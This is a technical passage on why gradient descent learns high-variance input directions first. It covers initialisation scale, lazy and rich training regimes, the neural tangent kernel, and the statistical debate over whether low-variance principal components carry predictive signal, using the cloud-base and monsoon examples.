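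The larger difference between the two methods comes late in training. If the later layers stop using a neuron, a becomes zero and full-batch training stops changing the neuron's first-layer weights. The irrelevant input then has no effect on the network's predictions, as it should, but it still has nonzero weights in the first layer. For *diagonal* networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights, Beneventano and colleagues show that the smallest weight in an irrelevant input's chain reaches zero first and the others then stop changing. The smallest weight is equally likely to be in any layer. With three layers and ten irrelevant inputs, the chance that full-batch training sets all ten first-layer weights to zero is less than 1 in 59,000.

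If the labels are noisy, small batches can keep the irrelevant weights shrinking, because individual batches still change the weights after the average gradient has vanished. In experiments with 15 inputs, of which only five mattered, the first-layer weights on the other ten stopped shrinking under full-batch training but continued towards zero with small batches, at a rate proportional to the step size divided by the batch size.

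The theorem assumes that the relevant and irrelevant inputs are uncorrelated, so these results don't show that small batches prevent false credit in the correlated pair, where the useless weight grows from zero before it shrinks. In a plain linear model trained on a fresh random example at each step, the weights follow the same path on average as in full-batch training, including the false credit. The theorem also doesn't apply to ReLU networks. Different examples activate different neurons, so corrections that would cancel in a linear network may not, and some irrelevant weights can grow. Beneventano and colleagues prove that *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, removes irrelevant inputs from the first layer in both linear and ReLU networks.

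### Illusory correlations in deep networks

Even when its inputs are entirely uncorrelated, a network can acquire a false association and later lose it. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, call these errors "illusory correlations". They wanted to explain why children sometimes believe things nobody could have taught them, such as that worms have bones.

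Saxe and colleagues give a small example with four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The network is told which item it has and must predict the item's properties, such as whether it can move, fly or swim. Each item has its own input, and the inputs are treated as uncorrelated with equal variance. Only the properties show that a canary is more like a salmon than like a rose.

A linear network with two layers of weights learns these properties in stages, starting with the broadest distinctions. It first learns what the four items have in common, then what separates animals from plants, and then what separates the bird from the fish. When it predicts whether a salmon can fly, with 1 meaning yes, the first stage contributes 1/4 because one item in four can fly. The second raises the prediction to 1/2 because one animal in two can fly. The third contributes −1/2, which brings the prediction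 to the correct answer of zero. In practice the stages overlap somewhat, but the prediction still rises and then falls.

A shallow network, with a single layer of weights, learns all these distinctions at the same speed. The positive and negative contributions grow in proportion, so the prediction moves steadily from its starting value to the right answer. Saxe and colleagues prove that shallow networks never produce illusory correlations in this setting.

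The correlated pair is a shallow model whose useless weight rises and falls, but it doesn't contradict their proof, which assumes uncorrelated inputs with equal variance. Under that assumption, every eigenvalue of Σ is the same and a shallow model has only one learning speed. The different speeds come from the variances of the inputs in the correlated pair and from depth in the salmon example. Depth makes a network learn a distinction faster when the inputs and outputs vary together more strongly along it.

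## Do depth and starting weights change the order?

The salmon example seems to contradict Hacohen and Weinshall's theorem. Both concern linear networks with several layers, but in the example the order of learning depends on the covariance between inputs and outputs, while in the theorem it depends on input variance.

The two results rest on different assumptions. Saxe and colleagues give all inputs the same variance and start the weights very close to zero, which is called *small initialisation*. Hacohen and Weinshall allow unequal variances and use very wide layers with random starting weights of ordinary size.

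### Two weights per feature

Suppose each feature passes through two weights in a row, a and b, so the model's overall weight on the feature is their product, u = ab. This model can represent only what a one-layer model can, but it trains differently.

With uncorrelated features, a one-layer weight changes at the rate λ(β − u), which equals s − λu because s = λβ. In the two-layer model, a change in a affects the prediction only after multiplication by b, and vice versa, so the gradient for each weight contains the other one:

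da/dt = b(s − λu)

db/dt = a(s − λu)

The product therefore changes at the rate

du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − λu)

If a and b start out equal, they stay equal. Then a² and b² both equal u, and

du/dt = 2u(s − λu)

While u is tiny, the term λu hardly matters and u grows exponentially at the rate 2s. Growth is slow at first because the rate is proportional to u itself. It speeds up as u increases and levels off as u approaches β, which gives an S-shaped curve. Starting from u₀, the feature is half learned at

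t = ln(β/u₀ − 1) / 2s

Here are the results for the two-feature example, where feature 1 has a variance of 10 and feature 2 contributes more to the target. In the two-layer model, both products start at 0.001.

| | Feature 1 (λ = 10, s = 2) | Feature 2 (λ = 1, s = 1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, half learned | t = 0.07 | t = 0.69 | 10 |
| Two layers, half learned | t = 1.3 | t = 3.5 | 2.6 |
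| One layer, 95% learned | t = 0.3 | t = 3.0 | 10 |
| Two layers, 95% learned | t = 2.1 | t = 4.9 | 2.4 |

The order is the same, but the gap is much narrower. As the starting value shrinks, the ratio slowly approaches 2, which is the ratio of the two features' covariances with the target.

Learning also happens in more distinct stages. When feature 1 is 95% learned, feature 2 is only 6% learned, compared with 26% in the one-layer model.

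Unlike in the one-layer model, a feature's coefficient affects how fast it is learned. Raising feature 2's coefficient from 1 to 4 is enough for it to be half learned at t = 1.04, before feature 1.

The two-layer model is still biased towards learning high-variance features faster. Since c = λβ², the covariance s equals the square root of λc. If two features contribute equally to the target and one has 100 times the variance, the two-layer model learns that feature roughly ten times as fast as the other, compared with 100 times as fast in a one-layer model.

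The size of the starting weights can also change the order. In the imaginary workforce, a two-layer model whose products start at 0.001 has half learned experience at t = 0.16 and education at t = 0.21. Experience comes first, even though education has a higher covariance with the wage (18 against 14.4), because the weight on experience only has to grow to 0.10, while the weight on education has to grow to 2. Education comes first only if the products start below about 0.0000006.

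### What whitening hides

Saxe and colleagues used small random starting weights because they wanted to study learning from almost no prior knowledge. They assumed the inputs were whitened only to simplify the mathematics.

Their network has many outputs, so the covariances between inputs and targets form a table with a row for each input and a column for each output. A standard decomposition of this table pairs combinations of inputs with combinations of outputs. For example, it can pair the distinction between animals and plants with the properties that differ between them. Each pair then follows the two-weight equation separately, with s measuring how strongly its two halves vary together. Learning a pair takes a time of roughly 1/s multiplied by a logarithm that depends on the starting weights.

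With λ = 1 for every direction, s equals β, so the network learns directions with larger coefficients first. This assumption makes all the input variances equal, so the result can't show any effect of unequal variances. Hacohen and Weinshall make this criticism of Saxe and colleagues' analysis. They also mention a later analysis by Gidel and colleagues that allows unequal variances but assumes that the inputs' principal components are also the directions that matter for the outputs. That assumption ties variance to the labels, and most datasets don't have this relationship.

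Whitening explains why variance is missing from Saxe and colleagues' rule. It doesn't explain why the labels are missing from Hacohen and Weinshall's.

### How the starting weights select the rule

In the two-weight model, a² and b² always change at the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant during training. If D is the size of this difference, then a² + b² = √(D² + 4u²), and

du/dt = √(D² + 4u²) × (s − λu)

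If D is much larger than 2β, the square root stays close to D throughout training. The equation then reduces to the one-layer equation with the step size multiplied by D, so input variance determines the order in which features are learned. If D is close to zero, the equation becomes 2u(s − λu), and a feature's covariance with the target determines how fast it is learned.

The next table shows the two-feature example with one weight starting at √D and the other at zero, so the model initially predicts zero.

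| D | Feature 1 half learned | Feature 2 half learned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | t = 0.007 | t = 0.07 | 10 |
| 1 | t = 0.07 | t = 0.60 | 8.7 |
| 0.1 | t = 0.48 | t = 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.01 | t = 1.1 | t = 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | t = 1.7 | t = 4.1 | 2.5 |

Xu and Ziyin (2024), in *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network*, solve a two-layer linear network of any width from any starting weights, provided the inputs vary in only one direction. They find that the squared learning speed is the sum of two terms. For a single pair of weights, their result amounts to

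speed² = (2s)² + (Dλ)²

The first term depends on the target, while the second depends only on the inputs and the starting weights. Since s = λβ, the first term is larger when 2β is greater than D. The speed at which a network learns can therefore depend mostly on the target for some features and mostly on variance for others.

Researchers call training *lazy* when the network behaves almost like a linear model around its starting weights, and *rich* or *feature learning* when its internal representation of the data changes substantially. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) explains that multiplying a network's output by a larger factor pushes it towards the lazy regime, because tiny weight changes are then enough to fit the target. A smaller factor pushes it towards the rich regime. The two regimes lead to qualitatively different solutions even in transformers, the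 networks behind modern language models.

### Wide networks with ordinary starting weights

A wide network has many pairs of weights for each feature. The weights have random signs, so the products of the pairs largely cancel when summed, and the network's initial predictions are near zero. The squared weights don't cancel because none of them are negative. In Hacohen and Weinshall's starting scheme, the squared weights attached to one input add up to about 1 in each layer. The total for two layers is therefore about 2, and this total plays the role of D.

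This agrees with their theorem. At the start of training, each step closes a fraction ηLλ of the remaining gap along a principal component, where L is the number of layers and the loss is averaged over the examples. Extra layers speed up learning along every component by the same factor, so they don't change the order.

The theorem assumes wide layers and small steps, and its approximations get worse as training continues. Hacohen and Weinshall checked the approximations in linear networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units, and they held until around the time test accuracy peaked, after about 100 passes through the data. A second theorem covers a later period, when some of the approximations have failed. Its formula is more complicated, but convergence along each component still depends on that component's variance.

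In another experiment, ten five-layer linear networks were trained to distinguish cats from dogs in small photographs. These networks were narrower than the theorem requires, with 1,024 units per layer for 3,072 inputs. Weights along the larger principal components still approached their best values and became similar across the ten networks sooner. Whitening the photographs removed both differences.

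Xu and Ziyin classify this way of scaling the starting weights, usually called Xavier or Glorot initialisation, as feature learning. This seems to contradict the theorem, but D ≈ 2 is neither tiny nor huge, so the regime depends on the coefficients. Hacohen and Weinshall observe that the best weights for their image data are often smaller along the higher-variance components. Small coefficients favour the variance rule, which may be why the rule describes those components well even in networks that aren't lazy overall.

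Changing a network's output scale and learning rate can move it between regimes. Xu and Ziyin did this with two-layer networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, and found that making a Xavier network lazy lowered its test accuracy by about 10%.

### Lazy and hasty training

*Lazy vs hasty* (George, Lajoie and Baratin, 2022) compares the two regimes in a single model, which follows du/dt = 2u(s − λu) along each principal component. Replacing the changing factor 2u with its starting value makes the model lazy. The learning speed then depends on λ and the starting weight, but not on the target.

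Lazy and ordinary training can learn the same features in opposite orders. In one constructed example, two features have variances of 10 and 1, and their covariances with the target are 1 and 10. If both weights start at the same small value, lazy training learns the first feature ten times as fast as the second, while ordinary training learns the second one first. As the starting weights approach zero, ordinary training finishes learning each feature before it noticeably starts on the next.

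To see whether real networks differ in a similar way, George and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10. They trained one version normally and made another nearly lazy by multiplying the change in the network's output by 100 and reducing the learning rate to match. Lazy training was slower, so they compared the two networks at the same average training loss.

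They ranked each photograph by how often networks trained without it classified it correctly. Both versions learned the easy photographs first, but the gap between easy and hard ones was larger in ordinary training. When 15% of the training labels were random, ordinary training also spent more of its time fitting the correct labels before memorising the wrong ones.

These experiments measure how hard the examples are, not the variance or covariance of the features, so they test the theory only indirectly. They do show that ordinary training isn't simply a faster version of lazy training.

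A network that is more sensitive to the target can still learn the wrong feature. A misleading feature can have a high covariance with the training labels, and in the two-weight equation, higher covariance speeds up learning whatever its source. In a collection of celebrity portraits, for example, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a network trained to recognise blond hair can use gender as a clue. Ordinary training led the network to rely on gender sooner than lazy training did. The lazy network was therefore more accurate early in training on test photographs balanced between the groups, although the difference later disappeared.

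### When features share a hidden layer

The two-weight equation gives each feature its own pair of weights, but in an ordinary two-layer network, every hidden unit receives all the features. George and colleagues point out that in earlier analyses, the number of separately learned directions can't exceed the number of outputs. A network that predicts a single number, such as a wage, would have only one such direction.

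*The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* analyses that case for inputs with a *spike*, a single direction with much larger variance than all the others. In one simulation with 30 inputs, the spike has a variance of 21 and every other direction has a variance of 1. The coefficient vector has length 1, with a component of 0.3 along the spike and 0.95 along one of the other directions.

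While the weights are tiny, they grow in proportion to the inputs' covariances with the target, which are 0.3 × 21 = 6.3 along the spike and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 across it. The network's overall weight vector therefore points almost along the spike, about 64 degrees away from the true coefficients. The loss barely changes at first, then falls sharply once the weights are large enough to noticeably affect the predictions.

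At the end of this phase, the network's weights are the best possible in that direction. The paper's formulas imply that they remove about 71% of the squared error in the simulation, even though the direction is badly wrong.

The weights then turn towards the true coefficients by growing in a second direction, at right angles to the first and in the same plane as the true coefficients. How long this phase takes depends mainly on 1/λ₂, where λ₂ is the input variance along the second direction. In the simulation λ₂ is only 1.45. The first phase takes about 1.7 of the paper's time units, and the formula for the second phase gives an upper limit of about 4.2 units to get within 5% of the final value.

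In the same run, covariance with the target sets the initial direction and speed, and input variance then sets the speed of the correction. There is no correction if there is no spike, or if the target depends only on the spike or not at all on it, because the covariances with the target already point in the right direction.

Sharing a hidden layer affects even uncorrelated features. In the two-feature example, the covariances are 2 and 1, so the weights initially grow in the ratio 2 to 1. If the first phase finished before the second began, feature 1's weight would be 0.24 (122% of its final value) and feature 2's would be 0.12 (12% of its final value). Training would then have to reduce the first weight and increase the second.

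The analysis of these phases assumes two linear layers, tiny starting weights, one spike and unlimited data, but some of the behaviour is more general. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) cites earlier work in which the directions a network learns line up while its weights are still small, in both linear and ReLU networks. A network can therefore begin to favour certain features while its loss is still flat at the start of training.

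### The first step in a deep linear network

*Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (Bhandarkar and Hanin, 2026) shows how early this preference can appear. Bhandarkar and Hanin calculate how a single gradient step changes each layer of a very wide linear network whose scaling lets its internal representation change during training.

Before the step, each layer is a random projection of the inputs that preserves the similarities between examples. Afterwards, each layer also stretches the data along one extra direction, given by the covariances between the inputs and the target. That direction now has more variance inside the network than it had in the original inputs. The amount of stretching is proportional to η² multiplied by

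ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6

where ℓ is the number of the layer. The second factor is 1 for the first layer, 5 for the second and 385 for the tenth, so one step changes deep layers much more than shallow ones.

The stretching doesn't necessarily improve predictions. Bhandarkar and Hanin fitted a ridge regression to the representation before and after the step. The step multiplied every prediction by the same constant, which is at least 1 and is exactly 1 without a ridge penalty. It therefore reduces the shrinkage caused by the penalty but doesn't change the relative weights on different inputs. They prove that the regression after the step can't beat a well-tuned ridge regression on the original inputs if all the inputs have equal variance or if the spike is unrelated to the target. It can do better only if the spike is strong and related to the target.

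### Variance in the network's own representation

A nonlinear network can learn a target that depends on something other than a weighted sum of the inputs, such as whether two pixels have the same brightness. We can't use the variances of the original inputs to predict how fast the network will learn such a target.

The *neural tangent kernel* extends the theory to this case. For small changes in the weights, a network's output is approximately

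initial output + sum over all weights of (change in the weight × slope for that weight)

Each weight's slope is how much the output for a given example changes per unit change in that weight. The linear model uses these slopes as its features, one for every weight in the network. The kernel is a table that holds, for every pair of examples, the dot product of their lists of slopes. Its eigenvalues take the place of λ, so gradient descent converges fastest along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

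In a one-layer linear model, the slopes of the output with respect to the weights are the inputs, so gradient descent learns high-variance input features first. In a very wide deep linear network, the kernel is proportional to that of the inputs, which gives the same order as Hacohen and Weinshall's theorem. In nonlinear networks, the order follows the variance of the slopes, which depends on the architecture and starting weights as well as the data.

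Variance in the raw inputs and variance in the kernel's features can still favour the same property. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) uses handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network has to separate the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9, and the colour matches the correct answer 90% of the time. The first two principal components mostly carry colour, both in the raw images and in the features of the neural tangent kernel.

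The kernel stays nearly constant only in lazy training. In the rich regime, the slopes change with the weights, so a feature that starts with little variance in the representation can gain variance. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) derives conditions under which training changes the overall distribution of variances in the representation. Training leaves the distribution almost unchanged in the paper's lazy regime, but changes it when the second layer starts with larger weights than the first and the network is scaled for strong feature learning.

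### A different bias towards low frequencies

Neural networks also tend to learn low-frequency functions, whose output changes slowly as the input changes, before high-frequency ones. This is called *spectral bias*. Frequency here depends on the labels, whereas the principal components depend only on the inputs.

For example, a feature can have high variance while the target rises and falls many times across the feature's range. Based on input variance alone, the feature should be easy to learn, but because of spectral bias, the network should take a long time to fit the oscillations. Conversely, the target may rise in a straight line with a feature that hardly varies.

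The two are easy to confuse when the inputs are photographs, because an image has frequencies of its own. The largest principal components of natural images are roughly the smooth, low-frequency patterns of light and dark, and the smallest are fine detail. But a function of those smooth patterns can still change rapidly from one image to the next.

Hacohen and Weinshall tested whether spectral bias could explain the order in which networks learn photographs. They scored each photograph by the share of its nearest neighbours that had the same label. If the neighbours have many different labels, the network presumably needs a rapidly varying function to classify the photograph. The correlation between this score and how early networks learned the photograph was 0.46 for a small set of mammal pictures but only 0.01 for a larger set from ImageNet.

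When they instead found the neighbours using the trained network's last hidden layer, the correlation for the mammals rose to 0.85. They conclude that spectral bias appears in the representation a network has learned, but doesn't necessarily control learning before that representation exists.

### Experiments with convolutional networks

Most of Hacohen and Weinshall's other experiments used convolutional networks, which are nonlinear and apply the same small filters across the whole image. They couldn't follow a separate weight for each principal component in such a network, so they measured the order in which networks learn individual photographs. For each photograph, they calculated the fraction of correct classifications across many networks and all stages of training. A high fraction means the networks learned the photograph early.

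The learning scores from convolutional and linear networks had a correlation of 0.85. A test of the connection with principal components used 100 convolutional networks trained to distinguish cats from dogs. Each photograph was also rated by the smallest number of leading principal components that a linear classifier needed to classify it correctly. The correlation between this number and the learning score was −0.93, so photographs that needed only the largest components tended to be learned earlier.

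This is strong evidence that the order is related to principal components, but it doesn't isolate the effect of variance, because the number of components needed depends on both the input variance and where the useful information is.

In another experiment, the researchers trained 100 networks on the mammal pictures and tested them throughout training on pictures reduced to the first 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 principal components. With 1 or 10 components, accuracy peaked after a few passes through the training data and then declined. With 100 or 1,000, it kept rising for longer. The networks apparently relied on the largest components early in training and used the others later.

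Whitening tests the role of variance more directly. Hacohen and Weinshall trained two groups of ten networks and checked whether both learned the photographs in the same order. For linear networks, the agreement was very high on normal photographs but fell sharply on whitened ones. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, whitening reduced the agreement much less, so something other than input variance must also produce a consistent order. But among the 20% of photographs the networks learned fastest, the correlation between the two groups fell by about half.

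The researchers also used the learning-speed bias to explain why networks take longer to fit random labels than real ones. Real labels often depend on the larger principal components, while random labels also require the smaller ones. Two-layer linear networks did learn shuffled labels more slowly. Whitening the images, which equalises the variances, removed the difference, so unequal variances account for the whole effect in these networks.

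Experiments with convolutional networks used new labels that a linear classifier could predict perfectly from the first 10, 50 or 500 principal components. One version started from the real labels and the other from shuffled ones. In both versions, the networks learned faster when fewer components were enough, and it made little difference whether the labels were related to the content of the photographs.

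The bias was weaker later in training. In a linear approximation of the convolutional networks, weights along the larger principal components became similar across networks sooner, mostly at the beginning of training. Many weights along the smallest components hardly changed. Hacohen and Weinshall suggest that the principal components of the raw images govern the start of training and that other factors, possibly including spectral bias, gradually take over.

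## In real data, does the useful signal lie in the high-variance directions?

Learning the high-variance directions first does little harm if the target depends mostly on them. It may not, because the inputs alone determine which directions have high variance, and the same inputs can be used to predict many different targets. Statisticians were arguing about how often high-variance directions are useful for predicting the target long before deep networks became popular.

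### Nature's tricks

Their argument was about *principal component regression*, which fits a linear model to the inputs' principal components after dropping some of them, usually those with the smallest variances. One reason to drop these is that their weights are hard to estimate, because a little noise in the target can greatly change the weight of a component that barely varies. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect, since by then it has fitted the leading components and hardly started on the last ones.

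*Fisher Lecture* (Cook, 2007) traces the history of the dispute. In a 1977 textbook, Mosteller and Tukey asked which combinations of the inputs would be likely to help predict a target that nobody had specified yet. They admitted that a malicious person who knew their choice could always invent a target that made it look horrible. But they believed, borrowing Einstein's words, that nature was "tricky, but not downright mean". Cox had argued in 1968 that there was "no logical reason" why the target shouldn't be closely tied to the least important component.

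Cook thought it optimistic to expect the leading components to contain all the essential information. He also suggested that the target might depend on just a few of the original inputs, with that information spread evenly over many components rather than concentrated in those with high or low variance.

Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, answered Mosteller and Tukey with data. He worried that textbooks had begun to recommend dropping low-variance components without checking whether they helped predict the target. Three of his four examples came from work published by others.

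| Target or field | Inputs | Low-variance component that mattered | Its share of the input variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical engineering | 9 | 8th | 0.06% |
| Date the monsoon begins | 10 | 10th | under 1% |
| Economics | 6 | 4th and 5th | 0.25% and 0.04% |
| Height of the cloud base | 3 | 3rd | 0.4% |

Jolliffe chose these examples to make a point, so we can't use them to judge how common such data are, though he suspected they were rather common. In the two best-known earlier examples, only the highest-variance components had been found to matter, the first three of five in one and the first six of thirteen in the other. But a later analysis of the second found that the seventh, eighth and twelfth components were important too.

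### Temperature, dewpoint and clouds

Jolliffe's cloud example is the most useful of the four because physics explains it. Airports need to predict the height of the cloud base. Rising air cools, and cloud forms where the air is cold enough for its water vapour to condense. The *dewpoint* is the temperature at which surface air would be saturated with vapour. If the surface temperature is far above the dewpoint, the air has to rise a long way before cloud forms.

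The height of the cloud base depends on the difference between the temperature and the dewpoint. A day with a temperature of 20°C and a dewpoint of 15°C should have its cloud base at about the same height as a day with 10°C and 5°C. On a day with 20°C and 19°C, the cloud should be much lower.

But temperature and dewpoint tend to rise and fall together, so their difference doesn't vary much. Suppose both have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ. Their principal components are then the sum and the difference, each divided by √2, with variances

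sum: σ²(1 + ρ)

difference: σ²(1 − ρ)

If two measurements have equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, their sum has 95% of the total variance and their difference only 5%. Either measurement alone explains just 5% of the variation in the difference, although the two together determine it exactly. Dividing each measurement by its standard deviation wouldn't change these percentages, because the variances are already equal.

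Jolliffe tested predictors of cloud height on data from Cardiff Airport for 1966–73. The inputs were temperature, dewpoint and sea-surface temperature. The last principal component, approximately temperature minus dewpoint, had only 0.4% of the total variance but was easily the best predictor.

The last component has 0.4% of the variance. The other two share the remaining 99.6%, so the first must have between 49.8% and 99.6%, or about 125 to 249 times as much as the last. Gradient descent would therefore take about 125 to 249 times as long to learn the last component as the first. With a step size of 1/λmax, it would fit the first component in one step but need roughly 370 to 750 steps to learn 95% of the last. With much smaller steps, the last component would be only 1% to 2% learned when the first reached 95%.

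Cook also mentions Hadi and Ling (1998) among those who gave examples of important trailing components. In the extreme case, the last component explains everything that the inputs can explain and the others contribute nothing. Gradient descent from zero then learns nothing from the leading components, since they have no covariance with the target, but their variance still limits the step size. With the Cardiff variances, more than 95% of the avoidable squared error would remain after training that would be long enough to learn 95% of a typical leading component, so someone watching the loss might conclude that the inputs were useless.

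### Why targets often follow the leading components

In practice, targets are often strongly correlated with the leading components. This is easy to explain when all the inputs are positively correlated with one another, because the first component is then a weighted average of them with only positive weights. If each input also tends to rise with the target, so will that average. For example, a pupil's marks in several subjects would probably predict later exam results in this way.

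Artemiou and Li (2009), in *On Principal Components and Regression*, looked for an explanation that doesn't require any such connection. They built on a conjecture of Li's, which *On the predictive potential of kernel principal components* restates. The conjecture is that if the coefficients and the inputs' covariance matrix are chosen at random, independently of each other, the first component is the most likely to have the strongest correlation with the target.

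Artemiou and Li proved a weaker version that compares two components at a time. The one with more variance has a better than even chance of having the larger squared correlation with the target. Jones and Artemiou (2018), in *On principal components regression with Hilbertian predictors*, set out the assumptions:

- The target is a linear function of the inputs plus independent noise.
- The coefficients are random and independent of both the inputs and their covariance matrix, and no region of possible coefficients has zero probability.
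- The covariance matrix is also random, and any of its directions is equally likely to get the largest variance, the second largest, and so on.

Ni (2011), in *Principal Component Regression Revisited*, followed up this result, and one of his theorems gives the exact probability when the coefficient vector is equally likely to point in any direction. The argument is short. A component's squared correlation with the target is its contribution, λβ², divided by the variance of the target. Component 1 therefore has the larger squared correlation when

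|β₂/β₁| < √(λ₁/λ₂)

If all directions are equally likely, the ratio β₂/β₁ follows a known distribution, the standard Cauchy distribution, and the probability is

(2/π) × arctan √(λ₁/λ₂)

| Ratio of variances λ₁/λ₂ | Chance that component 1 contributes more |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 100 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

If the target were chosen at random, the last component would contribute more than the first only 4% to 6% of the time with the Cardiff variances. But for physical reasons, cloud height depends on temperature and dewpoint with coefficients of opposite sign, and that is the combination that varies least.

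The theorem also doesn't imply that a large component contributes more than many small ones combined. Suppose one component has a variance of 10 and a thousand others have a variance of 0.1 each. The large component has a 94% chance of contributing more than any given small one. But contributions are on average proportional to variances, so the small ones together contribute on average ten times as much as the large one.

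Jones and Artemiou describe a result by Hall and Yang, who proved that when nothing is known about the target, keeping the leading components minimises the largest possible error in the fitted values. Omitting a component with variance λ and coefficient β adds λβ² to the error, so if the overall size of the coefficients is limited, the worst possible loss is smallest when the omitted variances are smallest. This guards against the worst case but doesn't imply that the worst case is rare.

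Artemiou and Li (2013) later extended the result from linear targets to single-index models, in which the target can depend nonlinearly on a weighted sum of the inputs. The most doubtful assumption seems to be that the coefficients are unrelated to the inputs' variances. In Hacohen and Weinshall's image data, the best weights were often smaller along the high-variance components, which weakens the tendency and could reverse it.

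### Photographs with the main components removed

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested which components of photographs help a network recognise objects. They calculated the principal components of the pixel values and kept either those with the largest variances or those with the smallest. They filtered all the training and test images this way before training a small image classifier called ResNet9, so no unfiltered images were used in training or testing.

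On TinyImagenet, a collection of small, varied photographs, the network was 45% accurate with the top components, which held 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% accurate with the bottom components, which held only 20%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the two sets overlap.

Keeping the bottom components also worked better on the other datasets, except those of images without backgrounds. It did so with or without *data augmentation* (training on altered copies of the images). Backgrounds, image resolution and how finely the classes were divided all affected this advantage.

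The variance of natural images is concentrated in relatively few directions, so the bottom set contains far more components than the top one. A typical leading component could therefore still be more informative than a typical trailing one. Even then, gradient descent would be slow to learn the information spread over thousands of low-variance directions.

Balestriero and LeCun also calculated, for seven datasets, how well a linear model could fit the labels using only the first k components. For images without backgrounds, 20% of the components were enough for a good fit. The fit was worse for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs but a tenth as many classes. For TinyImagenet, the fit improved linearly with k, so every component seemed to be needed.

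This straight line is weaker evidence than the accuracies of 45% and 55%, because it is calculated from the error on the training images, while the accuracies come from test images. In a finite training set, even a component unrelated to the labels fits them slightly by chance, and thousands of such components would produce a straight line too.

### Learned last, but by which network?

Balestriero and LeCun conclude that features useful for perception are learned last. Their evidence comes from *autoencoders*, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and then try to reconstruct it. In both convolutional and fully connected autoencoders, the highest-variance components appeared in the reconstructions first, and the lowest-variance ones appeared much later in training.

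Learning high-variance components first makes sense for reconstruction. The target is the image itself, so every component has a coefficient of 1 and its contribution equals its variance. The components learned fastest are therefore also the most important. A mismatch appears only when someone uses the compressed representation for another task, such as recognising objects.

The components that matter for recognition affect the pixel error so little that an autoencoder can reconstruct images well without learning a useful representation. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Balestriero and LeCun found autoencoders with about the same reconstruction error whose classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. The more accurate ones had received a classification signal during training. The same mismatch between reconstruction and recognition could explain why *masked autoencoders*, which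 reconstruct hidden parts of an image, keep getting better at classification even after 1,600 passes through ImageNet.

A classifier might learn the components in a different order, because it predicts labels instead of pixels and its learning speed can depend on how those labels covary with the inputs. But Hacohen and Weinshall's convolutional classifiers seemed to rely on the largest components first. This is compatible with the TinyImagenet result, because the leading components can be enough to classify easy photographs, while high accuracy requires the other components too.

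### Are the small components mostly noise?

The usual defence of dropping low-variance components is that they contain mostly noise. There is some truth in this. Suppose a component of the scene has true variance τ and the camera adds noise with variance ν. The component's measured variance is then τ + ν. If the target depends on the true value with coefficient β, the measured component's contribution is

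τβ² × τ/(τ + ν)

Noise reduces the contribution by only 10% if τ is nine times ν, by half if they are equal, and by 90% if τ is a ninth of ν. Noise of similar strength in every direction therefore affects the low-variance components most, and components with low enough variance should be nearly useless.

Components discarded by a fixed variance cutoff, such as 90% or 99%, can still contain useful signal. In *On the Application of Principal Component Analysis to Classification Problems*, Zheng and Rakovski (2021) classified electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They kept enough components for 99% of the variance, and the most common classification methods still lost between 1% and 6% of accuracy. Most of the useful signal was in the components they kept, but some was in the last 1% of the variance.

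The TinyImagenet experiment rules out the strong version of the noise argument, because a network can't reach 55% accuracy on noise alone. But it doesn't show that every low-variance component is useful. Much of the information could be in the highest-variance components of the bottom set, with thousands of noisy components below them.

### Measuring alignment in a dataset

For a linear model, anyone can measure alignment with a few calculations. First, subtract the mean from every input and scale the inputs exactly as they will be scaled in training, since a change of units changes the components. Then find the principal components and calculate each one's covariance with the target, s. Its contribution is

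c = s²/λ

which follows from s = λβ and c = λβ². Starting with the highest-variance component, add up the variances and the contributions separately. Plot the cumulative contribution, as a share of the total, against the cumulative share of input variance.

If the coefficients were equally large on average in every direction, the contributions would on average be proportional to the variances, and the curve would tend to follow the diagonal. A curve above the diagonal means that the target depends on the high-variance directions more than it would by chance. A curve below it means that the useful signal is mostly in directions that gradient descent learns late.

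In the monsoon study by Kung and Sharif (1980), described in Jolliffe's note, all ten components together explain about 87% of the variance in the date the monsoon begins.

| Components included | Share of input variance | Variance in onset date explained | Share of the explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1 | 26% | 3% | 3% |
| First 2 | 48% | 25% | 29% |
| First 4 | 76% | 26% | 30% |
| First 7 | 96% | 38% | 44% |
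| First 8 | 98% | 62% | 71% |
| All 10 | 100% | 87% | 100% |

The curve stays below the diagonal throughout. The last three components have about 4% of the input variance but account for more than half of what the inputs explain.

These numbers also predict how training proceeds, because the squared error left from each component at time t is c × e^(−2λt). When gradient descent has learned 95% of the first component, it has removed between 55% and 60% of the avoidable error. Removing 95% of that error takes at least seven times as long, mainly because of the tenth component.

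A monsoon begins only once a year, so datasets like this one are small, and some of the smaller contributions may be due to chance. In a sample of n examples, a component unrelated to the target still explains about 1/(n − 1) of the target's variance on average. With 21 examples, that is 5% per component. A safer method is to fit a linear model to the first k components of the training data, test it on new data, and repeat for different values of k.

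For classification, one can give each class its own target, equal to 1 for its members and 0 for everything else, and add up the contributions across classes. A linear measurement misses any signal that only a nonlinear model can use. For a deep network, one can instead train on inputs reduced to their top or bottom components, as Balestriero and LeCun did, or replace the inputs with the features of the neural tangent kernel.

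Training can be slow even when the curve lies on the diagonal. In Kunstner and Bach's word-prediction model, a word's share of the avoidable loss is proportional to its frequency, so the curve follows the diagonal exactly, but the many rare words still make training slow.

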